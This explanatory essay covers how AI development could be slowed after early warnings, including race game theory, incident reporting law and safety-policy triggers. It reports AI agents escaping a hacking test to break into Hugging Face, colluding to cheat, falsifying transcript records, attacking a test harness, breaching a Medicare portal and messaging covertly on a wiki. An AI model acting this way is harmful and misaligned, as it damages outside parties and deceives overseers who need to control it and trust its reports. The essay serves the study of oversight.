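# How AI development can be slowed or redirected after early warnings

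## Early warnings, and why rivals find it hard to change course

An early warning is evidence of a serious future harm that appears while people can still prevent it. In AI, the feared harms range from large cyberattacks to humanity losing control of systems more capable than itself. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), hold most of the power to act on a warning. A course correction is a lasting change, prompted by a warning, in what these companies build, how fast they build it, or what safeguards they use. Warnings have been much more common than corrections, partly because technologies get harder to change as the evidence about them improves. Competition also discourages corrections, because a company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a rival.

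### Kinds of warning, kinds of correction

Warnings fall into four kinds. One is an incident, which is harm, or a near miss, outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test reached the open internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) uses this incident as its worked example. Incidents are not hypothetical, but people can argue for a long time about what caused them.

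Test results come from situations that researchers set up on purpose, so the standard reply to them is that the set-up was contrived. In one test, OpenAI's 2024 model o1 won a hacking exercise by attacking the system that ran the exercise. The case appears in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing for a halt to frontier AI.

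Some warnings come from insiders, who can see unreleased work. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower growth in capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. It also reports that critics were suspicious and warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading firms.

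The last of the four kinds of warning is a trend, a measurement that keeps moving in a worrying direction without any single alarming event. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, point to the growing number of incidents of unpredictable AI behaviour. Trends can give the longest notice of the four, but they don't set a date by which anyone has to make a decision.

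The possible corrections differ mostly in which activities they allow to continue. Added safeguards, such as closer monitoring or a better-sealed test environment, allow training, release and use to continue. Delaying a release keeps a finished model from customers, but the company can still use it internally and train its successor. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities grow without halting development. A pause is a temporary stop to specified work, with a condition for resuming. In the best-known request for a pause, an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to spend six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. The proposed pause would have left every existing model in use.

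Prohibition is the most restrictive option. The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. The ban would not cover ordinary AI products. Because it could be lifted once those conditions were met, it is hard to distinguish from a very long pause.

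Even a complete pause in training doesn't remove the danger immediately. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster depends on the gap, D, between the most capable system and what safety research can handle. If safety advances at speed g during a pause, it closes the gap after a time D/g, and existing systems stay risky until then. For example, if capability is one unit ahead and safety advances half a unit a year, the pause has to last two years before the danger is gone.

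### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general difficulty of timing control over a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must both know the harms are coming and be able to change the technology, and that these two conditions rarely hold at once. Early on, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018) quote the full passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain, fairly, that people cite it far more than they read the rest of the book.

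Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could have foreseen what it would do to the air or to social life. By the time the damage was obvious, cars were everywhere and harder to change.

Collingridge's advice for controlling technology was to give up on prediction and favour decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and can be undone at little expense. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identified a problem with this advice. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer who can predict nothing cannot tell how much of that flexibility is worth paying for. Croy argued that people are seldom totally ignorant of a technology's effects, and that technologies are seldom impossible to change. People learn about the effects gradually, and they learn some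 of them early enough to act.

A technology seems easiest to change before its risks are known. An early warning helps with this dilemma to the extent that it brings knowledge forward to a time when change is still easy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that experience since the 1970s has been better than the dilemma's starkest form would suggest, partly because new technologies often carry familiar risks. For example, a new engine burns fuel, and chemists already know what burning fuel does. This helps less with AI, because the article counts diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest risks to manage, and a general-purpose model fits that description fairly well.

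### Lock-in

Collingridge called the late stage entrenchment; economists tend to call it lock-in. One source is sunk investment. Suppose a data centre costs 10 to build and will bring in 12 once running, ignoring operating costs. Before construction, cancelling costs the company 2. After construction, if nobody else wants the building, cancelling costs 12. The technology and the danger are the same on both dates, but after construction a warning has to outweigh a loss six times as large to stop the work. The sums in AI are large enough for this to matter. Roussel and colleagues mention Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which has a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment attached.

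Users who depend on a technology also make it hard to change. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many, and people who have arranged their work around a product will resist losing it. Investment and dependence can also reinforce each other. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle, in which electricity companies build capacity to meet a high forecast of demand, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast comes true. Data centres could easily follow the same pattern.

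Collingridge argues that competition makes all of this worse, because rivals compete to improve the same technology and stop looking at alternatives. This does not explain why two companies that both see a danger would both keep going.

### Two companies and two games

Two companies, A and B, must each choose to slow or to race. The numbers below are payoffs, which measure how good each company considers each outcome. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

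| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. So A should race either way. Uncertainty about B doesn't help. Let p be the probability that B slows:

- A's expected payoff from slowing is 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p.
- A's expected payoff from racing is 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p.

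Racing yields exactly 1 more, whatever p is. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, when each could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which underlies the familiar argument that "if we don't build it, then they will".

Now change two of the outcomes. Slowing together is worth 4 to each, and racing alone is worth only 3.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
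| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

- A's expected payoff from slowing is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p.
- A's expected payoff from racing is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Slowing is better when 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, that is, when p is above one half. At p = 0.6 slowing brings 2.8 and racing 2.6. At p = 0.4 it is 2.2 against 2.4, and A races. This is an assurance game: each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it does not. (Some of the literature calls it a trust dilemma or a stag hunt.)

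To turn the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game, a warning has to convince a company that winning alone is worth less than slowing together. The most direct way is to show that the winner of an unsafe race would share in the disaster. If both companies' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma fall by d whenever at least one of them races, slowing beats racing when p is above 1/d, so the companies need less trust in each other as the shared loss grows. No value of p is enough when d is 1 or less. The break-even value of p is one half when d is 2, as in the assurance game above, and a quarter when d is 4.

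Each rival needs some confidence that the other will slow down too, so its belief about the other matters as much as its belief about the danger. Suppose one of two rivals, A, finds something frightening in a private test and tells nobody. A now has more reason to slow down, but B doesn't know about the result and keeps racing. A knows B will keep racing, so it races too. A warning works on rivals only if both believe it and each expects the other to act on it. This is harder with more rivals. If slowing is worthwhile only when every rival slows, and each of seven rivals is independently 90% likely to do so, the chance that all seven do is about 48%.

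Supporters of racing treat the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, usually between the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that supporters overrate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and they argue that, on the same assumption, a race invites pre-emptive attack and raises the risk of losing control of the AI. Their illustrative payoffs, interpreted to fit their own definition of the game, are 10 each if both sides hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 for a lone racer against 0 for its rival. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in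 nine. That threshold depends on the value of 10 assigned to joint restraint, and a government that doubts the danger would assign a different value.

Roussel and colleagues make the dependence on belief explicit. In their model of two states, racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and they measure the cost of losing control against the value of a safe victory. For evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and little doubt about what superintelligence requires, their formulas give the following:

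- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, racing is the only stable outcome.
- Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.
- Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Evidence that victory would be less decisive than people think can therefore have some of the same effect as evidence of danger.

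The same pattern holds when each side can adjust its speed at any time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, both racing and pacing (keeping pace with safety) are stable in a middle range, and only pacing is stable when the risk is high. For two level companies to earn more by pacing than by racing for ever, the effective hazard, roughly the yearly chance of disaster from racing, must be at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of racing speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The expression equals the extra profit growth from racing. If g is one half and α − β is 10% a year, the hazard has to reach 5% a year before pacing together is more profitable. The model's companies care only about their own profit, so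 the threshold is probably higher than it would be for a board that also weighed other people's losses.

### Whether to wait for a bigger warning

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that there may never be an event frightening enough to change rivals' beliefs. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Weak systems make clumsy escape attempts in artificial settings, people get used to them, and the first competent attempt comes too late for anyone to learn from it. If a weaker system did cause a disaster, people might draw the wrong lesson. After an AI-assisted bioweapon, for instance, companies could say that the world quickly needs better defensive AI. The essay also cites COVID-19. Some scientists suspected a laboratory leak, but research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them continued largely unhindered.

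The COVID case is less clear-cut than the essay suggests. Nobody has settled where the virus came from, so the case may show what happens to a warning with a disputed cause more than what happens to warnings in general. The essay's description of humanity's response to AI warnings so far as a "collective shrug" dates from August 2025, before the heads of several frontier developers endorsed pacing. Governments had also taken some action by then. Roussel and colleagues list the American executive order of October 2023, which required developers to share safety test results, and the AI safety institutes that followed. But the next American president revoked that order in January 2025, and developers may not slow down even if their leaders endorse doing so.

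The reply to the pessimists is that prepared institutions can learn from small failures, as civil aviation does. Airlines and regulators track minor failures meticulously, and because aircraft are standardised, a lesson from one can apply to many. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes and rebuilt the spacecraft, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. If Anyone Builds It also uses the Apollo case, but argues that AI companies lack the understanding that let NASA find the fault in its rocket. When a model misbehaves, the essay says, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without learning what went wrong inside.

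That objection is strong against learning from small warnings the way engineers do, but weaker against coordinating on them. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes that AI companies, infrastructure operators and regulators tell one another in advance what each would do if a given kind of failure occurred. They could do this without understanding how a model works internally. In the assurance game, these commitments would directly raise p, each side's estimate of how likely the other is to slow, and a modest warning could then be enough to get both to slow. But this depends on the parties meaning what they say, and a company that expects to gain by racing has a strong incentive to promise falsely that it will slow.

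Both sides of this argument recommend preparing before a warning comes, and the preparation has a natural order. Someone has to establish what happened, since rivals have little reason to revise their beliefs when the cause of a warning is disputed. Developers need to have decided beforehand which findings oblige them to act. Then one company has to stop or change its work, and its rivals have to do the same. If companies refuse, the people they depend on have some leverage, starting with researchers and universities, then investors, lenders and insurers. Those groups can only encourage companies to act, but governments can compel them. Since no government rules every developer, countries also have to agree among themselves and check that the others are complying. Earlier technologies went through versions of this sequence, some successfully, and their records are the closest thing available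 to a test of whether it works.

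## Establishing what happened: incident reports and outside investigations

When an AI agent misbehaves inside a company, nearly all the evidence is in that company's own logs. For others to accept an account of what happened, staff have to notice the event, keep the records, and tell the people harmed and the authorities. Outsiders then have to investigate, and someone has to publish the findings. This process failed at different steps in two OpenAI incidents from the summer of 2026.

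### The Hugging Face incident as a timeline

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking an internal test of hacking ability. They cooperated without permission to try to cheat on the test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and a research model it never meant to release. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

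| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads on-call staff to the hacking test; they advise that it can continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shut the system down | OpenAI's incident responders |
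| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, which cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown party | The public |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack; it tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
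| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports | The public |

Hugging Face went public about the intrusion five days before OpenAI, the company responsible, did. By then Hugging Face had also reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data.

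OpenAI's monitoring let people see that something was wrong three times before the break-in. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the communication between agents, or did not understand what it meant, even after the shutdown of 5 July. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. A rule about who must be told of alarms and who can stop a test would have helped more than additional alarms.

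OpenAI and Hugging Face used their records to establish who was responsible for the attack. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced because of the attack. If OpenAI had wiped the affected machines, the two companies might have kept investigating the same incident separately.

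AI incidents can be harder to investigate because the agents involved may be able to edit the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that over 7% of the agent transcripts it studied contained entries the agents had falsified. The falsifications it found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no case of an agent successfully deleting its records afterwards, but could not rule it out.

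### Who investigated, and on whose terms

OpenAI first promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2026) reported in July that when journalists asked for details, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company was still investigating. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, as one of the experts assisting its lawyers. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers because doing so can keep findings confidential.

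Hugging Face published much more than OpenAI, and much sooner. Forlini (2026) compared the two companies' disclosures on 29 July in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face added a detailed timeline on 27 July, later changed the attack's stated duration, and on 30 July corrected what it had written about the role of third parties. Other companies may have the same weakness, so an early account with visible corrections is more useful to them than silence until the investigation is over.

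The outside investigation began on 29 July, when OpenAI reached an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

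OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signals in May and the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it ran its own investigation and whether its remedies would work. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, which METR had earlier proposed as a topic for such investigations. The investigators could not run the research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

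OpenAI could also redact anything in the report that was not already public. METR attached a statement that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is worth something, since METR could have refused to sign it. But METR also admits to worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. An investigator who needs the company's goodwill to get back in is still in a weak position, however honest the individuals are. (An embedded evaluator, an outside expert with lasting, employee-like access, would at least not have to negotiate entry after each incident.)

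Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught these agents making errors and describing plainly malicious behaviour too charitably, and it could not rule out that the agents had lied.

On 26 August OpenAI published 37 pages and the outside investigators published 91, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was out of scope. OpenAI is therefore the only source for much of the story, including everything before 26 June. The missed warnings are probably the most reliable part of its account, because a company has little reason to invent its own failures. Its assurances about the new safeguards deserve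 less trust until someone else can test them. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the new details scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". "Terrifying" seems harsh on the investigators, who listed those limits themselves, but fair as a criticism of letting the company under investigation decide what anyone else can check.

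### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. The Australian government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

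- OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs.
- OpenAI sent notice on 10 September, 29 days later. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for tip-offs from the public.
- Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a routine check of the inbox.
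- The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived.

The first delay is the easiest to excuse, because Australia's own agencies had not noticed the breach and OpenAI found it only by reviewing old records. The 29 days are harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew what had happened and whose system it was. The last nine days were mostly the government's fault, although a phone call to a named official would probably have shortened them.

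Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and called the way the government had been notified unacceptable. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them that Tuesday, twelve days after the email. Albanese dated the breach to 18 July, a month later than the tabled documents do. The government said nobody's personal information had been accessed, and the data later became public anyway. The harm was small, but if it had been larger, the government would have heard about it three months late, when it could no longer limit the damage.

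### OpenAI's published incident reports

In September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation or evade oversight. By 25 September it had published six reports besides the one on Hugging Face. That day it disclosed that agents had also behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. It paused training of its latest models within hours (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). By 16 October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June (Fortune, October 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

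No other frontier developer is known to have published a comparable series. A count of 19 could mean that OpenAI's agents misbehave more or that OpenAI looks harder, and outsiders can't tell which because they don't know how many cases it examined and left out. Outsiders have also found cases themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in September that independent researchers called the Nightingale collective had discovered that OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages on a mostly dormant German-language wiki for about two months. Transluce, an AI evaluator, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote.

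### What the law requires

Voluntary reports leave the timing and the selection to the company. Three sets of rules now limit that choice.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
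| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 to 15 days for other serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The reporting thresholds matter more than the deadlines. California's "critical safety incidents" include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The California Assembly's analysis of the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face incident killed or injured nobody, and no public estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion.

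Another category in the statute comes closer to covering the incident. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The July test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, and agents did falsify records. But OpenAI could dispute every part of that definition, and it would be the first to judge whether to report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the incident and that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote it, regards this as a mistake. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have made some autonomous behaviour reportable if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even before anyone was hurt, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *OpenAI asks California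 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the incident.

The Medicare breach falls further outside California's law, because it caused no physical harm and the agent got past a foreign government's controls, not OpenAI's. New York's law was not yet in force when either incident happened. Its amended definitions largely follow California's, so it probably would not have required a report anyway. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law that addresses incident reporting.

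In Europe, whether OpenAI had to report the breach depends on which model did the damage. The AI Act governs models that a company places on the EU market, and Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that it may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. If regulators treated Sol's part in the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach, the code would have required an initial report within five days of OpenAI learning of Sol's involvement, which means by 25 July. The duty already existed then, but regulators could not fine a company for ignoring it until 2 August. The Medicare agent was also internal, and even if the European duty had applied to it, the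 report would have gone to Brussels, not Canberra.

If both incidents had met every threshold and all three laws had been in force, the deadlines would have made a real difference to the Medicare case and almost none to the Hugging Face one. For Hugging Face, counting from 20 July, the deadlines would have been 23 July in New York, 25 July in Europe and 4 August in California. OpenAI went public on 21 July, and the problem was how long it took to realise what its agents had done. For Medicare, counting from 12 August, the deadlines would have been 15, 17 and 27 August, and OpenAI missed the last of these by two weeks.

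Rivals might not have learned much from a report to California either. CalMatters (2025) notes that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and that legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. The state will publish a summary report beginning in 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report, but it also keeps other developers from reading the reports and learning from them.

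### The near miss before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending in cloud toward Washington Dulles airport when it hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the flight for its approach. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet at once, while the controller assumed they would keep clear of the high ground themselves. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had an internal reporting scheme and warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

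The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA could also suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot or controller sends NASA an account with their name on a detachable strip. Analysts may telephone with questions before they return the strip. They then remove identifying details from the report, add it to a database, and alert those who can fix any urgent hazards. The FAA does not use the reports to punish the people who file them. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes.

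Separating reports from punishment gives people a reason to report their own mistakes. Suppose a mistake carries a penalty F, and the authorities have a probability q of discovering it on their own. If reporting leads to the penalty, a person who reports faces F, while the expected penalty for staying silent is only qF, which is lower whenever discovery is uncertain. If the penalty is waived for people who report, only those who stay silent risk it. The person who made the mistake is often the only one who knows about it, which makes q small and the waiver valuable.

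OpenAI's discovery on 5 July was a near miss of this kind. Agents had taken control of an internal system but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI reported the software flaw they had used to the software's maker, because the security industry has an established practice for reporting flaws. No similar practice existed for reporting what the agents had been doing. If OpenAI had been required to report such findings within 72 hours, it would have reported this one by 8 July, three days before the break-in began, though it is unclear whether anyone would have acted on the report in time.

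O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a similar system for dangerous AI capabilities, in which a government clearinghouse would receive reports from developers and researchers and pass the important ones to agencies able to respond. They warn that vague definitions could lead some companies to report too much, for fear of liability if they stay silent, and others to report too little, because they are unsure the law protects them. California has not separated reporting from punishment as fully as aviation has. Its attorney general enforces the law and may also pass incident reports to other parts of government. In Australia, the inquiry into the Medicare breach will examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, which may make other developers more reluctant to report incidents.

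Aviation's confidential reporting system would need some changes for AI. NASA can keep pilots anonymous because there are many thousands of them, but a report from one of a handful of frontier developers would be hard to disguise, so the protection would have to come from the waiver. Waivers also suit small, unintentional failures better than serious ones. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates without needing the airline's consent. It can demand records and publishes its findings, but it cannot punish anyone. Under aviation's rules, OpenAI's discovery of 5 July would have gone into the confidential system, and an investigator that OpenAI did not choose would have examined the break-in at Hugging Face.

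## Setting the triggers in advance

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge for themselves whether an alert justified stopping the hacking test. A trigger is a finding, specified in advance, that obliges a developer or an authority to act. Having one would have left the staff less to decide.

People can agree on a response more easily before a warning because nobody knows yet whose project it will stop. After a warning, stopping would set back a particular team, which may have a launch date and probably knows the model better than anyone who wants to stop the work. New evidence is usually ambiguous, so people who want to continue can find a respectable reason to do so. A published rule gives a company another reason to stop, because it would lose trust by breaking a public promise. Suppose a company rates the harm from stopping at 12 and the expected harm from continuing at 10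 on the same scale. Without a rule, it continues. If breaking a public promise would add 3 in lost trust, the harm from continuing rises to 13, and the company stops.

The drawback is that people have to write the rule when they know least about the danger, and they may tie it to the wrong finding. A usable trigger has five parts, shown here for a made-up rule about tests of hacking ability.

| Part | Example |
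|---|---|
| Capability or event | An agent reaches the internet or another machine without permission |
| Measurement | An automatic alert, which security staff confirm or dismiss within an hour |
| Required action | Stop all tests of that kind and preserve the records |
| Who decides | The head of security, who does not report to the team running the test |
| Test for resuming | Staff have closed the route the agent used, and a second team has tried and failed to get out |

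Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to act on what one of its teams saw in late May, about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. It also could not have resumed hacking tests on 7 July until a second team had tried to escape. The last two parts of the rule, who decides and what test must be met before resuming, are the easiest to leave vague. If nobody in particular has to decide, the decision falls to whoever is on duty. Without a test for resuming, a pause may end when people lose patience, and people are reluctant to start a pause they fear will never end.

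### Halting clauses in frontier safety policies

Most of the triggers that companies have published are in their frontier safety policies, which state the capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies as of December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Six, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do both. Amazon, xAI and Naver set conditions only for release. Covering only release leaves a serious gap, since about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

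The three leading companies wrote their clauses differently:

- Anthropic's policy (version 2.2) matched each "capability threshold" with required safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause the training until that security was in place.
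- OpenAI's framework (version 2) has two levels. It does not release a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At "Critical", which means a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, the safeguards must also cover development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.
- Google DeepMind's framework (version 3.0) uses "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). METR counts it among the policies with conditions for halting both release and development. The original version, from 2024, listed a hold only as one possible response.

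Most of these thresholds depend on judgement. Anthropic has run uplift trials to find out whether a model helps novices make a weapon, comparing people who can use the model with people who cannot. Someone still has to decide whether the measured difference is "significant". METR notes that xAI and Magic rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks. These leave less room for argument, but a benchmark score may have little to do with the danger. At all three leading companies, the company's own executives or committees decide. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a policy and comply with it, but lets them choose the thresholds.

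### Promises kept, loosened and dropped

Companies have a better record of adding safeguards than of promising to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and added safeguards before releasing it. In both cases the trigger worked as written, and the company still released the product. OpenAI's training pause of September 2026 followed unexpected behaviour by its agents rather than a capability test.

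Companies loosened their policies by adding exceptions for what rivals do. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites Anthropic's provision that it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, which requires OpenAI to announce the change publicly. The reasoning is that once one company has released a dangerous model, a second one adds little risk. But this lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If companies A and B both have such a clause, a lapse by A allows B to lower its safeguards, which then gives A a reason not to restore its own. Each company also decides for itself whether a rival's conduct triggers the clause, and may have only rumours as evidence.

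Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it was in the lead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

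This is an assurance game, in which each company is willing to slow only if it expects the others to, so an unconditional promise to slow is hard to keep. But the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to continue, and a promise that is dropped once it becomes hard to keep was never a strong signal to rivals. A company could answer Anthropic's objection and still make a commitment by promising to stop if named rivals also stop, but the companies would have to agree on what would trigger the stop.

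### Triggers that stop at the company's door

*The coordination gap* credits the published policies with firm commitments and named decision-makers, but criticizes their triggers for being internal to each company and divided by type of hazard, when many failures would involve more than one organization and more than one type of hazard. For example, a cyberattack could disable the safety systems of a biology laboratory, or a model could copy itself out of a company's control without becoming any more capable. The policies have no clear trigger for such cases. Companies, cloud providers and agencies would have to discuss their responses for the first time during a crisis, or act without knowing what the others were about to do.

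The proposed remedy is a "scenario response registry", run by a public authority. It would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel writes a library of possible failures.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside for it.
3. The registry compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
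4. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios need revising.

A plan would have to include the reasoning from signal to action, because two companies with the same threshold may still respond differently. Participants could keep some filings confidential among themselves.

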